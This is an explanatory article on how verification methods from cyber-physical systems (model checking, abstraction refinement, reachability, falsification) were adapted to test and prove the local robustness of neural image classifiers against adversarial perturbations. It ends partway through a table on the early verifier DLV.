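# Applying verification methods from cyber-physical systems to neural image classifiers, and what the search for counterexamples shows

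## What it means to search an image classifier for counterexamples

The verification of neural image classifiers is a branch of computer science that studies whether a small change to a picture can change the label a neural network gives it. Its methods come from engineers who build cyber-physical systems, which are machines, such as pacemakers, robots and cars, in which software senses and controls physical processes. These engineers have long written down precise requirements and then used programs to search for a counterexample, which is a specific input or run of the machine that breaks a requirement. Some of these programs can also prove that no counterexample exists. From about 2016, researchers rebuilt them for networks that classify images.

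*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the general procedure, in which a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property (a precise requirement on what the system does). It returns yes if the property holds, or no with a counterexample. For an image classifier, the system is the network and the environment is the set of changes that someone might make to a picture, but the property is harder to define.

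### From pixels to a margin

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one score per class. The input has one number for each pixel of a grey picture or three for each pixel of a colour one, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The class with the highest score is the label. The photographs in CIFAR-100, a standard test collection, are 32 by 32 pixels in colour, so a classifier for them turns 3,072 numbers into 100 scores. Each layer in between takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then, in most of the networks that verifiers handle, applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

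Write f_j(x) for the score of class j on image x, and let c be the correct class. The margin is the correct class's lead over its closest rival:

$$m(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x)$$

If the correct class, "cat", scores 4.1 and the runner-up, "dog", scores 3.6, the margin is 0.5. A negative margin is a misclassification, so searching for a wrong label means checking whether a single number can drop below zero. Only an exact tie needs a convention. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, require the correct class to score strictly higher than every other class, while Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, accept a margin of zero as safe.

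### Why nobody can write down "cat"

By comparison, *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, gives the requirement for a car with automatic emergency braking as a one-line formula. In words, whenever the car is moving, its distance to any object must exceed Δ, the minimum safe distance. The US rule on emergency braking, as SEMA News reported it, will require cars to stop and avoid contact with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour. Contact is easy to recognize, so a recording of a single test drive that ends in contact is a counterexample.

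There is no formal specification for "this picture shows a cat". A rule about ears and whiskers would have to work on raw pixel values and cover cats seen from behind, cats in the dark and cats partly hidden by a sofa. People train networks on examples because they cannot write such a rule. Seshia, Desai and colleagues call a formal specification of a task that mimics human perception "very hard, if not impossible" to write.

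Requirements are hard to write for an image classifier more because its inputs are pixels than because it is a neural network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives the example of ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its five inputs are measurements such as distance and relative speed. Each has a meaning that a single pixel lacks, so its engineers could require, for instance, that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

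Engineers therefore use a weaker requirement. They take a picture whose label they already know and require the network to give the same label to every picture close to it. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the images a network will receive in practice, so small regions around known images serve as a substitute. The requirement only tests whether the network's answer is stable within such a region, and whether that answer is correct depends on the label a human gave the original picture.

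### Local robustness, and three ways to measure a change

The name for this property is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an image x, with radius ε, if

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon: \quad m(x') > 0$$

The double bars denote the size of the change from x to x′, and ε is the largest change allowed. This property is a special case of the form that Liu and colleagues use for all properties of networks, which says that if the input lies in one set, then the output lies in another. A counterexample is any x′ within ε of x whose margin is negative. Most researchers call this an adversarial example, and Szegedy and colleagues reported such examples in 2013.

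The word "local" matters because no useful classifier could keep its label stable around every possible image. If a picture of a cat fades slowly into a picture of a dog, the label has to change somewhere, and the two images on either side of that change can be arbitrarily close together.

Whether two images count as close depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the difference between them. Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the three usual norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. L0 is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L-infinity is the largest difference in any single pixel value, with no limit on how many values change.

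The L0, L2 and L-infinity norms can give very different measures of the same change. Shifting all 3,072 values in a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture by 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, gives an L0 change of 1,024 pixels (the whole picture), an L2 change of about 0.22 and an L-infinity change of about 0.004. Turning one black pixel white gives an L0 change of 1, an L2 change of about 1.7 and an L-infinity change of 1, the maximum. A network could be robust to either change and fragile under the other, so a statement about robustness has no definite meaning unless it gives the norm and the radius.

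Most verifiers work with L-infinity, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes. One mathematical attraction is that each pixel value has its own lower and upper limit, so the set of allowed images is a box. Work on the other norms continues, and *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies robustness under L0. None of these norms matches how people see differences between images. Shifting a sharp photograph one pixel to the left can be a large change under all three, though hardly anyone would notice it. At the other extreme, Carlini and Wagner made a large ImageNet classifier mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody can see.

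### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a "picture" with a single value x, which may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The network computes two hidden values and then a margin:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad m = 1.5 - (a + b)$$

In local robustness terms, the known image is x = 0 and the radius is 1. At x = 0, both hidden values are 0 and the margin is 1.5. At x = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 0, and the margin is 1. The question is whether the margin becomes negative anywhere in the range.

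Replacing 1.5 with 0.8 makes x = 1 a counterexample. The hidden values there are 1 and 0, so one line of arithmetic confirms that the margin is negative, 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. With 1.5, neither of the two inputs above is a counterexample, but there are infinitely many other inputs between −1 and 1.

### Testing, falsification and verification

Testing means trying inputs of one's own choosing, as in the example two paragraphs earlier. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method for classifiers, which is to apply blur, rain, snow or a change of brightness to a set of pictures and count how many labels stay the same. The result applies only to the pictures tested and cannot cover the whole region around even one of them. At a radius of 1/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR picture can go down a step, stay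 the same or go up a step, which allows up to 3^3072 pictures, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

Falsification is a search that aims to fail the network. Each attempt guides the next one towards a violation, but there is no promise of covering everything. Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Safety verification for deep neural networks with provable guarantees*, points out that repeating such a search does not make it exhaustive. Verification establishes that no counterexample exists in the stated set, which requires reasoning about whole regions of inputs at once. (Usage varies. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry count a best-effort search as formal verification too, provided it starts from a formal specification.)

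The standard falsifier for classifiers is the gradient attack, and in particular projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works like this:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the radius.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it or lowering it would hurt the correct class.
3. Move every value a small step in the harmful direction.
4. Pull any value that has left the allowed range back to its limit. This is the "projection".
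5. Stop if the margin is negative. Otherwise repeat, and after a set number of steps start again from another random point.

In symbols, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

where α is the step size, Π is the projection and L is the training loss for network weights θ and correct label y. The loss generally rises as the correct class loses ground, so pushing it up tends to push the margin down.

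Suppose this attack runs on the small network with 0.8, starting from x = 0.3 with steps of 0.4. The margin starts at 0.5. Raising x lowers it, so the attack moves to 0.7, where the margin is 0.1, and then to 1.1, which the projection pulls back to 1. The margin there is −0.2, so the attack succeeds. If the attack starts at exactly x = 0, it never moves, because common software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to zero, which makes the gradient zero. It therefore misses the counterexample at x = 1, which is one reason attacks use random restarts.

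Taking repeated steps also helps. An older attack takes a single step of full size, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that it underestimates how vulnerable networks are. Mądry and colleagues tested PGD, which takes repeated steps, by starting it from 100,000 random points for each of five pictures. The final losses for each picture clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients will rarely do much better, but conceded that the search might have missed isolated points with much higher loss.

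An attack can fail even when counterexamples exist. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the defended networks.

On the small network with 1.5, the attack from x = 0.3 also ends at x = 1, where the margin is 0.5. It finds no counterexample, but one may still exist.

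### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as true, so when a sound verifier returns "robust", the network is robust. A verifier is complete if, given unlimited time, it would determine whether any property it is asked about holds.

Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Szász and colleagues define completeness as returning "true" for every true property, and they observe that a plain attack meets this definition if it returns "true" whenever it finds no counterexample. Such an attack is unsound. Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a complete verifier never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that is not real.

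*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes tools that illustrate both shortfalls. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs PGD first. If PGD finds no counterexample, the tool computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over the whole region, and returns "unknown" if that bound is too low to prove the property. The method is sound but incomplete, since the bound can be too low even when the true margin is positive. SobolBox samples the network and looks for its extreme outputs. If those are on the safe side, it declares the property true, a verdict that its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound.

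A verifier with both virtues can be slow, because deciding such properties exactly for ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every case. Each ReLU is either active (positive input) or inactive, and a verifier may have to consider the combinations. The small network has only two ReLUs, but Huang's *Testing Deep Neural Networks* gives a figure of more than 2^10,000 patterns for realistic networks.

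### Counterexample, proof or timeout

In practice, every search has a time limit. Ladner and colleagues define a competition question, or "instance", as a network, a property and a time limit, which is 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 picture. A search can end in three ways.

A search can produce a counterexample, which is the easiest result to trust because anyone can feed the image to the network and check the scores, however the program found it. When two competition tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the one reporting a violation and accept its answer only if the counterexample is confirmed. A confirmed counterexample shows that the network is not robust at that image and radius, but not that such images are common or that a camera would ever record one.

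A sound verifier can prove that all 3^3072 pictures within the chosen radius keep the right label. The proof applies only to one network, one image, one norm and one radius, so it does not cover the next photograph in the collection or a slightly larger radius.

The maximum safe radius of an image is the distance to its nearest counterexample. A proof at radius ε shows that the maximum safe radius is at least ε, and a counterexample at distance d shows that it is at most d. For the small network with 0.8, the counterexample at x = 1 shows that the maximum safe radius around x = 0 is at most 1. The input x = 0.9 is also a counterexample, with a margin of −0.1, so the radius is at most 0.9.

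The search can also time out, which means it reaches its time limit without finding a counterexample or proving that none exists. An incomplete verifier may also give up early and return "unknown", which has the same effect for the user. Either result means only that this program, on this hardware, did not settle the question in the time it ran. A timeout alone does not show that the network is probably robust, even if a long search found no counterexample, or that it is probably fragile, even if a long search could not prove it safe.

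Researchers must decide how to count these cases in their results. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses a verifier to check parts of trained networks, gave each query 45 seconds and left the timeouts out of its robustness statistics. Timeouts made up 1% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 5% on TaxiNet, a network for steering aircraft on the ground. Omitting 1% of cases can hardly matter, but omitting 30 or 40% could change the result completely, because the images on which a verifier times out may differ from the ones it can handle.

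## Counterexample search in software, medical devices and robots before 2016

Unfinished searches were a problem in software verification long before anyone ran a verifier on an image classifier. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out a tool that decides for every program whether it is correct, so every tool involves a compromise. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that a tool can rely on a person's help, handle only some programs, or sometimes raise a false alarm or fail to finish. The methods later applied to image classifiers all involve such compromises, and engineers first developed these methods on programs, pacemakers and robots.

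### Exploring every state of a program

Clarke and Emerson, and independently Queille and Sifakis, invented model checking in the 1980s. An engineer describes a system as a finite set of states and the allowed steps between them, and a program visits every state the system can reach. For example, two traffic lights at a crossing, each red, amber or green, must never both be green. There are only nine combinations, so the program can follow every allowed change and check for a counterexample, which is a sequence that ends with both lights green.

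The number of states multiplies with each light added, and forty such lights have more than 10^19 combinations. Symbolic model checking eases this problem by using compact formulas that each represent many states at once. Urban and Miné report particular success with hardware, for example at Intel, because a chip has a finite number of states. If a system has infinitely many states or is too large, someone must build a simplified model by hand. The checker's proofs then apply to the model, which may differ from the system.

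Bounded model checking works directly on source code but follows each run only for a fixed number of steps. Suppose a counter starts at 0, a loop adds 3 on every round, and the counter must never exceed 10. A tool such as CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs, writes the rounds as constraints (x₁ = x₀ + 3, x₂ = x₁ + 3 and so on) and passes them to a solver, which checks whether any value can exceed 10. With a limit of three rounds, the solver correctly finds no violation because the counter only reaches 9, but this result doesn't cover the fourth round, when the counter reaches 12.

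The solver is usually a SAT solver, which handles statements that are either true or false, or an SMT solver, which also handles arithmetic. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a survey from 2018, show how an SMT solver works with three constraints:

$$x \ge y, \qquad (y > 0 \ \text{ or } \ x > 0), \qquad y \le 0$$

The solver first replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable: A for x ≥ y, B for y > 0 and C for x > 0. The last constraint becomes "not B". A SAT solver looks for truth values that satisfy the constraints and finds A true, B false and C true. An arithmetic component then checks whether x ≥ y, x > 0 and y ≤ 0 can hold together. They can, for example with x = 1 and y = 0. If they could not, this component would return the conflicting comparisons, and the SAT solver would search again with that combination excluded.

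For a program, a solution to the constraints is a counterexample. If no solution exists, the property is proved up to the chosen number of steps. The "or" in the second constraint makes the search branch, and a ReLU does the same because it has two cases.

### Abstraction and false alarms

A single 32-bit variable in a program can take more than four billion values. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) avoids listing them by checking a coarse version of the program that tracks only a few yes-or-no facts. The coarse version allows everything the real program can do, plus some things it cannot. If the coarse version is safe, so is the program. A counterexample found in the coarse version may be spurious, meaning that the real program could never behave that way.

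Microsoft used this method to check Windows device drivers, the programs that connect an operating system to hardware. Imagine a rule that a driver must never release a lock it does not hold, where a lock gives one task sole use of some resource. The driver takes the lock only if a certain flag is on, and later releases it only if that flag is on. The check could go as follows:

1. The coarse version tracks only whether the driver holds the lock. It ignores the flag, so it allows both choices at both places.
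2. The checker finds a run in which the driver skips taking the lock and then releases it.
3. The tool compares this run with the real code. The flag would have to be off at the first place and on at the second, but nothing in between changes it, so the counterexample is spurious.
4. The tool adds "the flag is on" to the facts it tracks and checks again. This time there is no bad run, which proves that the real driver obeys the rule.

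In some cases the refinement never ends. Abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in the late 1970s, avoids this risk by fixing the level of detail in advance. A tool might record only the lowest and highest value that each variable can have at each point in the program. Such an analysis always finishes, but it can leave false alarms for a person to sort out. However, Astrée, a tool of this kind that engineers use on aircraft software, handles programs of a few million lines and, according to Urban and Miné, raises very few false alarms.

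### A pacemaker and a heart that can do anything

A pacemaker acts on a heart, and the heart's response determines what the pacemaker does next. Jiang, Pajic and Mangharam argue in *Model-based Closed-loop Testing of Implantable Pacemakers* that testers can therefore miss faults if they generate inputs without regard to the heart's state. Testers can instead check a model of the pacemaker together with a model of the heart.

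*Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker* (2012) used UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, to check a model of a pacemaker. Jiang, Pajic and colleagues based the model on descriptions from the manufacturer Boston Scientific. The pacemaker has one lead in an upper chamber of the heart and one in a lower chamber, and sends a pulse when it senses no natural beat before a deadline. The lower chamber must beat at least once every 1,000 milliseconds. After a beat in the upper chamber, the pacemaker waits 150 milliseconds for the lower chamber to beat before pacing it. It must not pace the lower chamber within 400 milliseconds of that chamber's last beat.

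In their very simple heart model, each chamber waits for some time within a chosen range after each beat, then beats again. If the range runs from zero to infinity, the model covers every input the pacemaker could receive, including rhythms that no patient has. The basic pacemaker satisfied both the 1,000-millisecond and the 400-millisecond rule for all of these inputs.

The two rules did not cover everything that can go wrong. In one disorder the upper chambers beat too fast, but the heart's own wiring filters out most of the extra beats before they reach the lower chambers. A pacemaker designed to follow every upper beat with a lower one bypasses this filter and speeds up the lower chambers. UPPAAL confirmed that the model could keep lower beats at most 400 milliseconds apart indefinitely, even when the lower chambers' own beats were a healthy 500 to 800 milliseconds apart. Neither rule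 forbids a steady gap of exactly 400 milliseconds, so a search for violations would not have reported the problem. The researchers found it because they knew about the disorder and wrote a query for it.

Manufacturers handle this disorder with an algorithm called mode switch, which detects a fast rhythm in the heart's upper chambers and temporarily stops following it. Jiang and colleagues added mode switch to their model and checked both rules again. The 400-millisecond rule still held, but the 1,000-millisecond rule failed.

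The counterexample occurs when the pacemaker switches back to its normal mode. In normal mode, if it senses nothing, it paces the upper chamber 850 milliseconds after the last lower beat and the lower chamber 150 milliseconds later, exactly at the 1,000-millisecond deadline. While mode switch is active, it does not pace the upper chamber, so a natural upper beat can arrive at, for example, 950 milliseconds and trigger the return to normal mode. The pacemaker then starts its usual 150-millisecond wait and paces the lower chamber at 1,100 milliseconds, which is 100 milliseconds late. In the worst case it is 150 milliseconds late. This fault is in a model built from published descriptions, and whether an implanted device would pace late depends on code that the model leaves out.

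A heart model that can do anything also produces counterexamples that no real heart could. In a follow-up, *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues built a series of heart models, from a cell-level model of heart tissue up to the simple random version. They started with the simplest model and moved to a more detailed one whenever a counterexample was spurious, or was realistic but could equally describe a harmless condition. They manually refined the models and judged whether a real heart could behave that way, whereas the original CEGAR method automates both steps. The follow-up also covered all possible combinations of the pacemaker's timing settings, while the earlier study had checked one typical set.

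In *Quantitative verification of implantable cardiac pacemakers over hybrid heart models*, Chen, Diciolla and colleagues (2014) developed an approximate method for answering numerical questions about pacemakers, such as how long the battery lasts. The method uses heart models that combine continuous change with sudden events. Kwiatkowska and Mereacre, two members of that team, report experiments that varied two of the pacemaker's timing settings and calculated the battery charge over one minute.

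An early implementation of this work used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which assigns a probability to each step and calculates how likely a bad outcome is. If a robot's gripper misses an object one time in ten, independently each time, and may try three times, the chance that it fails altogether is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. This meets a requirement that the chance of total failure stay below 0.01. Violating the requirement would take a set of failing runs whose combined probability reaches that limit, not just one failed run.

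### Following a whole set of motions

Robots and vehicles move continuously, so no checker can list their states one by one. They also switch between modes, for instance when the brakes come on. Engineers call a system that does both a hybrid system. A reachability tool starts from a set of possible states and calculates where the whole set can go, instead of simulating one motion at a time.

A cart rolls towards a wall at a constant speed between 1.9 and 2.1 metres per second. It starts between 10 and 11 metres away and brakes after four seconds. At that point its distance from the wall is between 10 − 8.4 = 1.6 metres and 11 − 7.6 = 3.4 metres. If it never needs more than 1.5 metres to stop, it cannot hit the wall. This calculation covers infinitely many starting positions and speeds.

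For most real machines the exact set is too expensive to compute. Tools calculate a larger set that is certain to contain it:

$$R \subseteq \hat{R}, \qquad \hat{R} \cap U = \emptyset \ \Rightarrow \ \text{the system is safe}$$

Here R is the true reachable set, R̂ is the larger set and U contains the unsafe states. If R̂ overlaps U, the system may still be safe. Suppose the cart is between 0 and 1 metre along a track and pulls a trailer exactly 2 metres behind it. The trailer is then between −2 and −1. A tool that stores only these two ranges computes a gap of anywhere from 1 to 3 metres, because the ranges don't show that the cart and trailer move together. If the safety rule requires a gap of at least 1.5 metres, the tool raises a false alarm. Better tools use shapes with slanted sides, such as zonotopes, which preserve some of these relationships. CORA and NNV later applied such sets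 to neural networks.

These calculations can be fast enough to run while a machine is moving. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) describes work by Stanley Bak and colleagues on the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a more complex one. Bak's team calculated bounds on the system's future behaviour in tens of milliseconds, and the bounds became tighter with more calculation time. With up-to-date bounds, the system could keep using the complex controller in more situations.

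Long runs remain hard to check. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry point out in *RampoNN* (2025) that a control program with k possible paths in each cycle has k^H possible sequences over H cycles. With three paths and 20 cycles, that is about 3.5 billion sequences. Checking one cycle at a time is not enough, because a harmful result may appear only after many decisions that each looked harmless.

### Turning a requirement into a number

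When a machine is too complicated to prove anything about, engineers can still try to make it fail, using tools such as S-TaLiRo and Breach. These tools need a simulator of the machine and a requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time such as "always" and "eventually". They give each simulated run a score, called its robustness, which makes the search more than trial and error. The score is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not, and its size shows by how much.

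Suppose the requirement is "the gap between beats never exceeds 1.0 s" and a run has gaps of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 seconds. The gaps are below the limit by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 seconds. "Never" covers the whole run, so the score is the smallest of these:

$$\rho = \min(1.0 - 0.8,\ 1.0 - 0.9,\ 1.0 - 0.95) = 0.05$$

This run is barely safe. A run with a negative score would be a counterexample, such as the one with the 1,100-millisecond gap in the pacemaker model, which scores −0.1.

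*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) gives a few rules for scoring more complicated requirements. "Both φ and ψ" takes the lower of the two scores, and "not φ" reverses the sign. "Always φ" takes the lowest score over time, while "eventually φ" takes the highest, because φ needs to hold only once.

Finding a counterexample then becomes a problem of minimising a number:

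1. Choose an input, such as a pattern of heartbeats or of pressure on a car's accelerator.
2. Simulate the machine and calculate the robustness of the run.
3. Stop if it is negative.
4. Otherwise use the scores so far to choose another input that may score lower, and repeat until the time runs out.

S-TaLiRo and Breach choose new inputs by numerical optimisation and partly random search, so they also work on machines whose internal equations are unknown. But they cannot prove safety, and Dreossi and colleagues say that nobody should expect a proof for such systems. The score can also be a poor guide. A run with one gap of 0.95 seconds and a run in which every gap is 0.95 seconds both score 0.05, although the second may be much closer to a general failure.

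A classifier's margin plays the role that robustness plays here. For a picture of a cat, the requirement is that "cat" scores higher than "dog", higher than "truck" and higher than every other class. By the rule for "both", the robustness of this requirement is the smallest of the leads:

$$\min_{j \neq c}\,\bigl(f_c(x) - f_j(x)\bigr) = f_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x) = m(x)$$

A gradient attack on a classifier and a search for a dangerous heartbeat both look for an input that makes a number fall below zero. The attack can use a gradient to decide how to change the input, whereas a falsifier with only a simulator has to work this out from repeated runs.

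### A robot arm and three hidden neurons

In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella applied abstraction refinement to neural networks. Urban and Miné describe this as the first formal verification method for such networks. Pulina and Tacchella checked whether the output stays between two limits as long as each input stays within a given range.

Pulina and Tacchella's networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Solvers for linear arithmetic cannot handle this curve, so they divided it into pieces and replaced each piece with simple bounds. In a simplified example, the input to one sigmoid lies between 0 and 0.9, and the output must stay below 0.8. On the piece from 0 to 2, the curve rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. An abstraction that records only these limits allows an input of 0.9 to give 0.85, which breaks the rule. The real sigmoid gives about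 0.71, so the counterexample is spurious. With a shorter piece, from 0 to 1, the upper limit falls to about 0.73 and the rule holds.

The full method builds such an abstraction of the whole network and passes it to a solver called HySAT. If the abstract network is safe, so is the real one. If the solver returns a counterexample, the program runs the real network on that input. If the real output also violates the safety condition, the network is unsafe. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the program makes the abstraction finer and tries again. This is called counterexample-triggered refinement, because a spurious counterexample shows that the abstraction needs more detail but not where.

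Pulina and Tacchella tested their method on an industrial robot arm with six joints. *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), a blog post about the paper, describes a network that took the six joint angles and predicted the position of the end of the arm. The network had three hidden neurons and learned from 141 examples. Even if every example showed a safe position, the network's predictions could still leave the safe region. The method could prove that they stayed inside it. Pulina and Tacchella also retrained the network on the spurious counterexamples, which moved its outputs closer to the safe range. This was practical because training took 0.64 seconds, as far as the post's author could tell.

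The post also argues that a line of code could keep the output within limits by cutting off any value outside them, and that nobody needed a network to calculate the arm's position, which follows from its joint angles by ordinary geometry. Both objections are fair, but they concern the choice of example more than the method. A follow-up paper in 2011 used a more convincing task, predicting the forces and torques in an arm from the positions and speeds of its joints.

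Network size was the more serious limit. Urban and Miné report that making the abstraction ten times as precise made the set of constraints a hundred times as large, even with three hidden neurons. Pulina and Tacchella later compared several solvers on networks with up to 20 hidden neurons, and the method still scaled poorly. In their 2018 survey with Leofante and Narodytska, they acknowledge that their approach handled only tens of neurons and would hardly extend to modern networks. Later solvers checked the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have 300 hidden neurons each.

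### From joint angles to pixels

Much of this work carried over to image classifiers. Researchers could write a network as constraints for a solver, follow a set of pictures through its layers as reachability tools follow a set of positions, or use the network's margin to guide a search. Kwiatkowska describes neural network verifiers that use constraint solving or reachable sets, and mentions statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities by sampling, for networks with uncertain weights. Classifiers are easier than pacemakers in one respect, because an ordinary classifier processes a picture once, from the first layer to the last. Unlike the counter, it has no later rounds in which a fault could appear.

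One difficulty with image classifiers is the number of input values. Halving the range of each of the arm's six joint angles divides the possible inputs into 2^6, or 64, regions. Doing the same for the 3,072 values of a small colour picture gives 2^3072 regions, a number with 925 digits. Refinement is also harder to direct. In the driver, the missing fact was a flag that the tool could read in the code, but a network has thousands of neurons and no obvious sign of which ones matter.

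The pacemaker team also had usable equations for the world outside the device, because a heartbeat can come at any time and a clock is enough to describe that. Engineers know every weight in a neural image classifier, but they have no comparable equations for the images a camera will deliver.

Pacemaker engineers could also write their requirements in milliseconds. In 2016, the blog post's author doubted that a range of allowed outputs would make sense for a network that recognises pizzas or pedestrians, and thought that a better starting point might be a property that Pulina and Tacchella called local safety in their 2011 paper. As the author understood it, an input close to a training example should produce an output close to that example's output.

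## The first exhaustive searches of image classifiers, 2016 to 2019

Researchers could estimate the local robustness of an image classifier before they could prove anything about it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues looked for the closest image that a network puts in a chosen wrong class. For an image x with n pixel values and a wrong label l, the problem is to

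$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

where r is the change to the image and f gives the network's label. Szegedy and colleagues considered the exact answer too hard to compute, so they approximated it. They replaced the condition on the label with a penalty and minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) with a standard optimisation method, adjusting c until the resulting image had the wrong label. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The loss of a neural network can have many valleys, and the search may end in the wrong one.

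The approximation still found counterexamples reliably. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that for some collections of photographs, such as ImageNet, people could not see any difference between the counterexamples and the originals. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that random sampling near an image worked much less well because counterexamples are sparse among the many possible pictures. An approximate search, however, gives only an upper limit on the maximum safe radius.

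In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues searched for counterexamples only in the region around an image where no ReLU switches between active and inactive. The whole network is a single linear function in that region, so linear programming, a fast method for minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, can find the nearest counterexample there. They measured a 23-layer network for CIFAR-10 and found it surprisingly fragile. They also found that networks tuned for robustness can overfit to the adversarial examples used in the tuning.

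But the nearest counterexample may lie outside the linear region. Suppose the small network from the first section has the margin 0.8 − (a + 2b), and the known input is x = 0.1. For positive x, the margin becomes negative just past x = 0.8, at a distance of 0.7. For negative x, it becomes negative just past x = −0.4, at a distance of only 0.5. A search that stays on the positive side therefore overestimates the network's robustness. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) add in *Reluplex* that it is unclear what to do when a ReLU is exactly at its switching point, as both ReLUs in the small network are at x = 0.

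### Huang and colleagues: covering a region with steps

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) set out to search the whole region around an image. Their tool, DLV, starts from a chosen region and a chosen set of manipulations. The region contains images so close to the original that a person would give them all the same label. The manipulations are changes that should not affect the label, such as scratches, bad weather, and changes of camera angle or lighting. In the experiments, though, a manipulation only raised or lowered some of the values in one layer of the network by a fixed step.

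The search works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from the values it produces in a hidden layer.
2. Apply every manipulation, then every manipulation to each of the results, and so on until the values leave the region.
3. Check the label at each point. A changed label is a possible counterexample.
4. If no label changes, move to the next layer. Choose a region there that covers the previous one, and steps fine enough to reproduce the previous steps.
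5. Stop at a counterexample or at the output layer.

This turns an infinite region into a finite set of points, which is called discretisation. It is reasonable for images because a pixel value in an ordinary image file has only 256 levels. If the tool moved every pixel by one level at a time, it would eventually visit every picture in the region. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such a search would be impractical, so DLV takes larger steps and changes fewer values.

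Larger steps can miss a counterexample, and searching deeper layers is meant to find it. Huang and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with two inputs that decides whether a point lies above or below a curve. The known point was (3.59, 1.11), and the region extended 1.0 in each direction. With steps of 1.0, the tool checked only nine points. All had the same label, although the region also contained points of the other class. The tool then selected two of the 20 neurons in the first hidden layer and took steps in their values. It translated these steps back into inputs, which differed from the first nine, and one of them had the other label.

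The SMT solver Z3 searches for a region and step sizes in the next layer such that, for every point and step in the earlier layer, some sequence of steps in the next layer reproduces that step. It also works backwards from changed neuron values to find an image that would produce them. If no such image exists, the tool discards the supposed counterexample.

### When "none found" is a proof

Huang and colleagues prove that a search that finds no counterexample guarantees safety if its sequences of steps cover the whole region and every step is minimal. A minimal step cannot jump over a patch of images with a different label, so it is enough to check its two ends. They concede that computing minimal steps is not practical.

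DLV departs from these conditions to save time. Reproducing the earlier steps exactly led to steps so small that the search took too long, so the tool allows a small error. It also divides the selected neurons into groups, five to a group in the image experiments, and assumes that the groups are independent. If each neuron had only two settings, 150 neurons would have 2^150 combinations, a 46-digit number, while 30 groups of five searched separately would have 30 × 32, or 960. However, the search can miss a counterexample that needs a particular combination of changes in several groups.

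The choice of neurons restricts the search even more. DLV picks the neurons whose values are furthest from the layer's average, on the theory that they carry the most explicit information about the picture.

| Image collection | Parameters in the network | Most neurons the search could change |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 600,810 | 150 of 21,632 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1,250,858 | 500 |
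| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 138,357,544 | 20,000 of 3,211,264 |

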